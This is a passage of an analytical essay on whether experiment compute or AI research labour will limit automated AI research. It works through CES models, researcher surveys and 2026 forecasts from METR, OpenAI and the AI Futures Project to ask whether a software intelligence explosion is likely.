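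Suppose experiment compute grew 100-million-fold between 2012 and today, and research labour grew 1,000-fold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs matter equally today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.6%. If they mattered equally in 2012, doubling compute today would add only 0.6%. Either way, more of one input would have added almost nothing at one end of the period, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's continued spending on both. If ρ is −0.1 and the inputs matter equally today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by 18%, which is much more believable.

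This argument does not work against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by nearly as much as a factor of 100 million. Forethought argues that it has fallen worldwide over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, but progress did not slow down. That is evidence against a strict limit, though the worldwide total may be the wrong measure. A leading company that spent more each year could have kept its own number of near-frontier experiments steady while the total fell.

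### When better software also makes experiments cheaper

The CES function describes research at one moment. To find out whether progress would accelerate, a model also has to include the effect of today's discoveries on tomorrow's research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simple version in which AI does all the work. If C is the compute that runs the AI researchers and A is the efficiency of their software, then:

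L = C × A

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and δ is a constant. With compute C fixed, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency A keeps rising if λ is greater than β, which makes the exponent on A greater than 1.

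Ord notes that this model represents more AI labour, not more intelligent AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens efficiency gains to population growth. Without these gains, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and in that model a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth.

These equations leave out experiments. When Whitfill and Wu include them, the result depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as in Ord's model. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiment compute eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a constant human staff would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

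In the intermediate case, σ = 1, only labour's share of the research effort feeds back into progress. Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio λ/β, the "returns to research", for three fields of AI. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If labour is the only input, progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1. But if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the ratios fall by two-thirds, to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows down.

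That calculation assumes that better software runs more AI researchers but no more experiments. Forethought objects that more efficient algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so both inputs can grow on the same chips. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.67, and compute again has two-thirds of the weight:

| What a doubling of software efficiency does | Exponent on A | Result |
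|---|---|---|
| Doubles AI researchers, same number of experiments | 0.4 + 1/3 = 0.73 | Growth slows |
| Doubles AI researchers, 32% more experiments | 0.4 + 1/3 + 0.27 = 1.00 | Growth stays constant |
| Doubles both | 0.4 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.40 | Growth accelerates |

The last result doesn't depend on σ. In any CES function, doubling both inputs doubles the output, so even perfect complements don't stop the acceleration if labour and experiments grow together. It remains open whether useful experiments do need less compute as software improves, and a low elasticity alone can't settle this.

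More efficient software may not ease a compute bottleneck if each new generation of models needs larger experiments. It lets a company run more experiments on the same compute, but it also makes the company's largest training run more powerful. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's economic model, these two effects cancel out. A company could avoid this for a while by holding its largest models at the same capability and reducing the compute they need. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the most advanced models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small models and may get better at it.

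### Some experiments have to wait for others

Even a company with plenty of labour and compute can't do all its research at once. The models above leave out this limit, so in them an enormous increase in researchers produces an almost immediate jump in progress. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

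According to Trammell, AI research has the same problem because each step of a training run depends on earlier steps, and some experiments make sense only after others have finished. Faster chips would shorten such a sequence, but more chips of the same speed might not.

Researchers also have to divide the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Copies of one AI model can share code and logs easily, but they tend to have the same biases. The four agents in Athanor, for example, all chose the same public dataset.

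Trammell's model therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. Research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the earlier results still hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may take longer, and if it improves too slowly, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

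Nobody has measured how quickly the technology for coordinating agents improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether more agents can be added before extra ones stop helping.

### What five AI researchers expected

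Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five researchers who were current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. In this scenario, the copies had their own compute, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

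The researchers estimated how quickly one of their past projects would have gone and what would have delayed it. They then estimated how long the company would need to make several years of normal progress, and discussed ways around a shortage of compute. Most named how long experiments take to run as the main constraint. The report summarises their estimates of the overall speed-up as 2 to 20 times.

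| Researcher | Normal progress → time needed | Speed-up | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years → 2 years | 1.5× | 5% |
| | 10 years → 4 to 5 years | 2–2.5× | |
| | 30 years → 10 years | 3× | |
| 2 | 5 years → 18 months | 3.3× | More than from removing all bugs (1.5–2×) |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 years | 20× | 10× |
| 4 | 3 years → 0.3 years | 10× | "massively speeds things up" |
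| | 10 years → 3 to 4 years | 2.5–3.3× | |
| 5 | 3 years → 1 year | 3× | 15–20% |
| | 10 years → 1 to 2 years | 5–10× | |

The last column is the speed-up for the experimental part of a project. Two of the researchers thought smaller experiments would save very little time, while another expected a tenfold improvement. Their guesses about the benefit of dividing resources better between people and teams varied even more, from 5% to between 10 and 100 times. One warned that some methods work only in large models, so small tests can miss them.

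These figures are informed guesses, since no company has had 900 times its normal labour. The interviewers found all five interviewees through their own professional networks, and the upper end of the range comes from one person. The interviews also took place well before coding agents became common in AI companies.

Even if the range is accurate, it does not settle the main question. In the CES function with equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 doubles the pace of progress if ρ is −1 and multiplies it by 20 if ρ is about −0.07. Those values span almost all of the disagreement between Epoch AI and Forethought.

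### Why tests on agents don't measure the company's elasticity

The gain from extra GPUs depends on how much useful labour the agent supplies, as well as on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. So if Codex wrote no better papers with H100s than with an older GPU in the agent experiments, it doesn't follow that compute is unimportant and labour can do without it.

Take a weak agent that supplies a tenth as much research labour as the earlier example and a strong one that supplies ten times as much. Both start with the same compute and then receive eight times as much:

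| Agent | Complements (ρ = −0.4) | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | Substitutes (ρ = 0.61, or σ = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.6× | 2.8× | 6.2× |
| Strong | 3.6× | 2.8× | 1.9× |

If compute and labour are complements, a weak agent gains little from more GPUs because it has few good ideas, while a strong agent gains much more from the same GPUs. A flat result for a weak agent therefore doesn't suggest that a strong agent would also get one, and may even suggest the opposite. But an agent may also get a flat result because it leaves GPUs idle or because reviewers miss the improvement, and neither cause is related to the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

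Testing a strong and a weak agent with one GPU and with eight would help show which column is right, but only if output is measured on a scale where "twice as much" has a clear meaning. Review scores and leaderboard percentiles aren't suitable, because a rise from 4 to 5 on a reviewer's scale doesn't mean the agent produced 25% more research.

Better judgement can also increase effective compute directly. *TasteVal* points out that Cunningham and colleagues' model leaves this out, because more capable AI in that model helps only by doing more research work per unit of inference compute. Adding copies of the same agent cannot raise the ceiling, but doubling an agent's compute multiplier effectively doubles K in the CES function, which raises the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 11.3.

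Companies also differ from benchmarks in that their AI research agents and experiments may compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, inference and experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much experiment compute this growth has displaced.

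A company could measure the elasticity most directly by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such an experiment cheaper. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

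The survey would probably give answers too imprecise to distinguish between values of ρ, though it would be easy to run. With equal weights, doubling the staff would speed up progress by 33% if ρ were −1, 38% if it were −0.4 and 41% if it were 0, and few managers could tell these speedups apart. Much larger increases in labour are possible with AI agents. A project with 100 times as many agents as another and the same GPUs would progress 3.9 times as fast if ρ were −0.4 and ten times as fast if it were 0.

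## What the evidence implies for forecasts

Better GPUs did little for at least one research agent of early 2026, which suggests that the agent lacked skill. This finding fits both fast and slow forecasts of AI progress, because those forecasts also depend on how quickly agents' skill will improve and whether compute will limit more skilled agents.

### Where compute enters a forecast

Forecasting automated AI research requires estimating when agents will be able to replace researchers, how much faster research will then go, and how long the speed-up will last.

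The date depends on "effective compute", the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. A company that doubles both has four times the effective compute. The date also depends on experiment compute, because researchers use it to find more efficient software. After the date, the speed-up depends on how far AI labour can replace experiments. How long the speed-up lasts depends on whether AI labour and experiments grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

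*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute the largest possible role:

Y = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, C is training compute, A is software efficiency and E is experiment compute. The model does not include labour. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth of all compute would therefore also halve the growth of software efficiency, and AI progress overall would slow down.

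Such a slowdown is possible because, as Epoch AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's total has grown. Within a few years they may hold so much of that total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does. But the model assumes that even a million extra AI researchers would change nothing, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

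### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives labour a much larger role. In its model, AI automates coding first and then research taste. The number of experiments a company can run is a CES function of its coding labour and experiment compute, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. If only coding speeds up, the company eventually runs short of GPUs, but better taste lets it learn more from the experiments it can run.

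The model starts from the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to estimate this from how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and extrapolate the doubling time of the result. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI today, the result is 0.5. Two doublings would raise it to 2, which means engineers would work three times as fast as they would without AI.

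The group's timelines were already getting shorter before November. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November change was much larger. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

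| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, kept consistent with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

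Most of the methods rely on recent data from one company, so the agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date also moves later if the model has to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

#### The evidence from Anthropic

The update's main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is close to the historical rate plus 80% of the 0.9 increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, they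 had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

If research depends heavily on compute, doubling the pace of AI progress through labour alone takes far more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that software and training compute contribute equally to progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten today, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

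METR's result, if correct, is some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck. If compute is fixed and the CES function weights labour and compute equally, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 22 times the labour at ρ = −0.4, and no amount of labour would be enough at ρ = −1.

But Anthropic's experiment compute was probably not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress would then require either 3.5 times as much labour alone or twice as much of both labour and compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The AI-driven speed-up would then be below about 1.45, calculated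 in the same way as the 1.7.

METR's findings don't settle whether compute limits AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this does not cover experiment compute. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This second finding matters most for compute, but outsiders can't check it because, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

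The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *My picture of the present in AI* earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.6 in engineering but only about 1.15 in overall progress.

### Forethought's estimate

Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast when AI will be able to replace researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen next if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. It calls a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" but adds that nobody can be confident either way. This judgement assumes that AI has automated all of AI research and that people don't intervene to slow it down.

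The estimate depends mainly on the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought suggests that full automation might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. The last column below assumes the first doubling takes one month.

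| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 13 times |
| 0.7 | Takes 35% longer | 46 times |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 4,096 times |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | Infinite after 3.4 months |

In reality, physical limits would stop progress before it became infinite.

Forethought's best guess from past data is that r is between 1 and 4. The data come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so Forethought lowers the range to 0.5–2 for fixed hardware. That range includes both a steady slowdown and an explosion within months. The reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement, and is equivalent to giving labour and compute equal weight in research.

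Compute also affects the starting point. Shortening the doubling time from six months to one is a sixfold speed-up, slightly more than the 5.7-fold maximum possible with fixed compute if ρ were −0.4 and the weights were equal.

Forethought discusses two ways hardware could prevent an explosion. One is a shortage of experiments, which more efficient software and better-designed experiments might relieve. The other is the months it takes to train each new model. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train three times as fast and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

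Past data may also overstate how much software can improve without more hardware. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. Researchers with fixed hardware could not keep moving to larger scales, so r might be much lower for them. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

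### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives a more direct view of agents' skill. It uses the company's records to estimate how often agents complete, without help, the research tasks that staff give them.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains are good evidence that agents have become more useful to researchers. They don't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the mix of tasks also changed and staff may have learned what to delegate. They also don't show that agents can choose research questions, because staff chose the tasks. The Rundown AI reports that the staff OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that OpenAI's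 agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days, the October rate comes to $600,000 a year. These figures cover only inference compute, so they show that OpenAI is willing to supply its researchers with a great deal of AI labour, but not how many GPUs the researchers' experiments use or whether the researchers have too few GPUs.

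The number of experiments is more informative. OpenAI's September *Research acceleration* report (2026) says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Both the use of coding agents and the available compute had risen, so either could be the cause. The pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026) writes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that, in the November charts, experiments per researcher have almost levelled off, even though token use has grown by about 900% since July.

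A shortage of GPUs could explain why agents are writing far more code but running about the same number of experiments. But the experiments may have become larger, or the agents may be doing other work, such as fixing infrastructure. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by publishing the GPU-hours per experiment and how long experiments wait for a GPU.

Grendel1209 also argues that the flat line casts doubt on METR's estimate for Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind. This argument is less convincing because the number of experiments may not be a good measure of progress. Agents with better judgement might learn more from the same number of experiments.

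### Three ways the bottleneck could move

The evidence so far fits three cases, which make different predictions about compute.

| | More chips for experiments | Better models | A limit on experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill stays the limit | Little gain | The main source of gains | Little delay |
| Compute becomes the limit | Little gain now, a large gain later | Large gains at first, then smaller ones | Little delay now, a cap on progress later |
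| Agents keep getting more from fixed compute | Some gain at every stage | Large gains that continue | A delay, but no cap |

In all three cases, a limit on training compute would also slow the arrival of better models.

#### Skill stays the limit

If new models write better code but still choose weak experiments and misread the results, companies could fill data centres with research agents and mostly get more mediocre studies. A Superhuman AI Researcher would then arrive later than Lifland and colleagues expect, because research taste is one of the skills it needs.

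The claim that more GPUs do little to improve agents' research can only be true of research without a reliable automatic score, since AIRA2 did much better with four GPUs than with one on Kaggle competitions, which are scored automatically. The claim would look wrong even for research without such a score if strong agents on open-ended projects produced clearly better work with eight GPUs than with one, as judged by reviewers who could see the code and logs.

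#### Compute becomes the limit

In this scenario, agents learn to design good experiments but then don't have enough GPUs to run them. OpenAI leans toward this view in its September report, writing that compute "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish".

The CES function shows how the value of compute would change. With equal weights, ρ at −0.4 and compute starting at 1:

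| Agents' research labour | Effect of doubling compute | Effect of halving compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +20% | −20% |
| 1 | +38% | −31% |
| 100 | +80% | −46% |

A government that tested a compute limit while agents were weak would therefore underestimate the limit's later effect. Tadepalli argues that the importance of research compute is a reason to restrict it through regulation. This case supports that argument most strongly, because a limit would eventually cap research no matter how good the agents became.

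A limit on compute would have to cover a company's total. In August, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra models, and the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning with them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that a 17% increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

The strongest evidence against this case would be a company whose research keeps accelerating as it adds far more AI labour while holding its experiment compute fixed. Weaker evidence would be companies continuing to move chips from experiments to agents, because companies short of experiments should eventually move chips the other way.

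#### Agents keep getting more from fixed compute

Better agents might also keep finding ways to learn more from each GPU-hour. *TasteVal* reports that the compute multiplier of leading models has recently doubled about every three months, which supports this possibility. If that trend applied to all AI research, a company that lost half of its experiment compute would offset the loss in three months, and one that lost 90% would do so in about ten. This would fit a forecast like the AI Futures Project's, in which better research taste makes up for a shortage of GPUs.

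Those figures are optimistic. The trend comes from small tasks with a clear score, and the models that produced it came from companies whose compute was growing rapidly. The trend might not continue if compute stopped growing.

The case would fail if multipliers stopped rising while a company's hardware stayed fixed. It would also fail if the best agents' advantage disappeared in experiments that need hundreds of GPUs, where the results of small tests may no longer apply.

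### Why the same finding can mean slower or faster progress

Zhang and colleagues were describing one agent in early 2026 when they wrote that compute is not the bottleneck in ResearchArena. One could read their finding as a reason to expect slow progress. If agents can't turn GPUs into good research, buying more GPUs for their experiments won't bring automation much closer, and companies will depend on human researchers for longer.

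But a shortage of skill can end much faster than a shortage of chips. New data centres take years to build, whereas a company can run a better model on the GPUs it already has as soon as training ends. In the CES example with ρ at −0.4, doubling the compute of agents that supply 0.1 units of labour increases their progress by only 20%. If a better model raised their labour to 10 units, the same hardware, including the GPUs that weak agents waste today, would produce ten times as much progress.

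The longer the skill shortage lasts, the larger that sudden gain could be, because companies will have more GPUs by the time the shortage ends. But according to Forethought, the later AI automates research, the less likely an explosion becomes, because people will already have found more of the easy software improvements.
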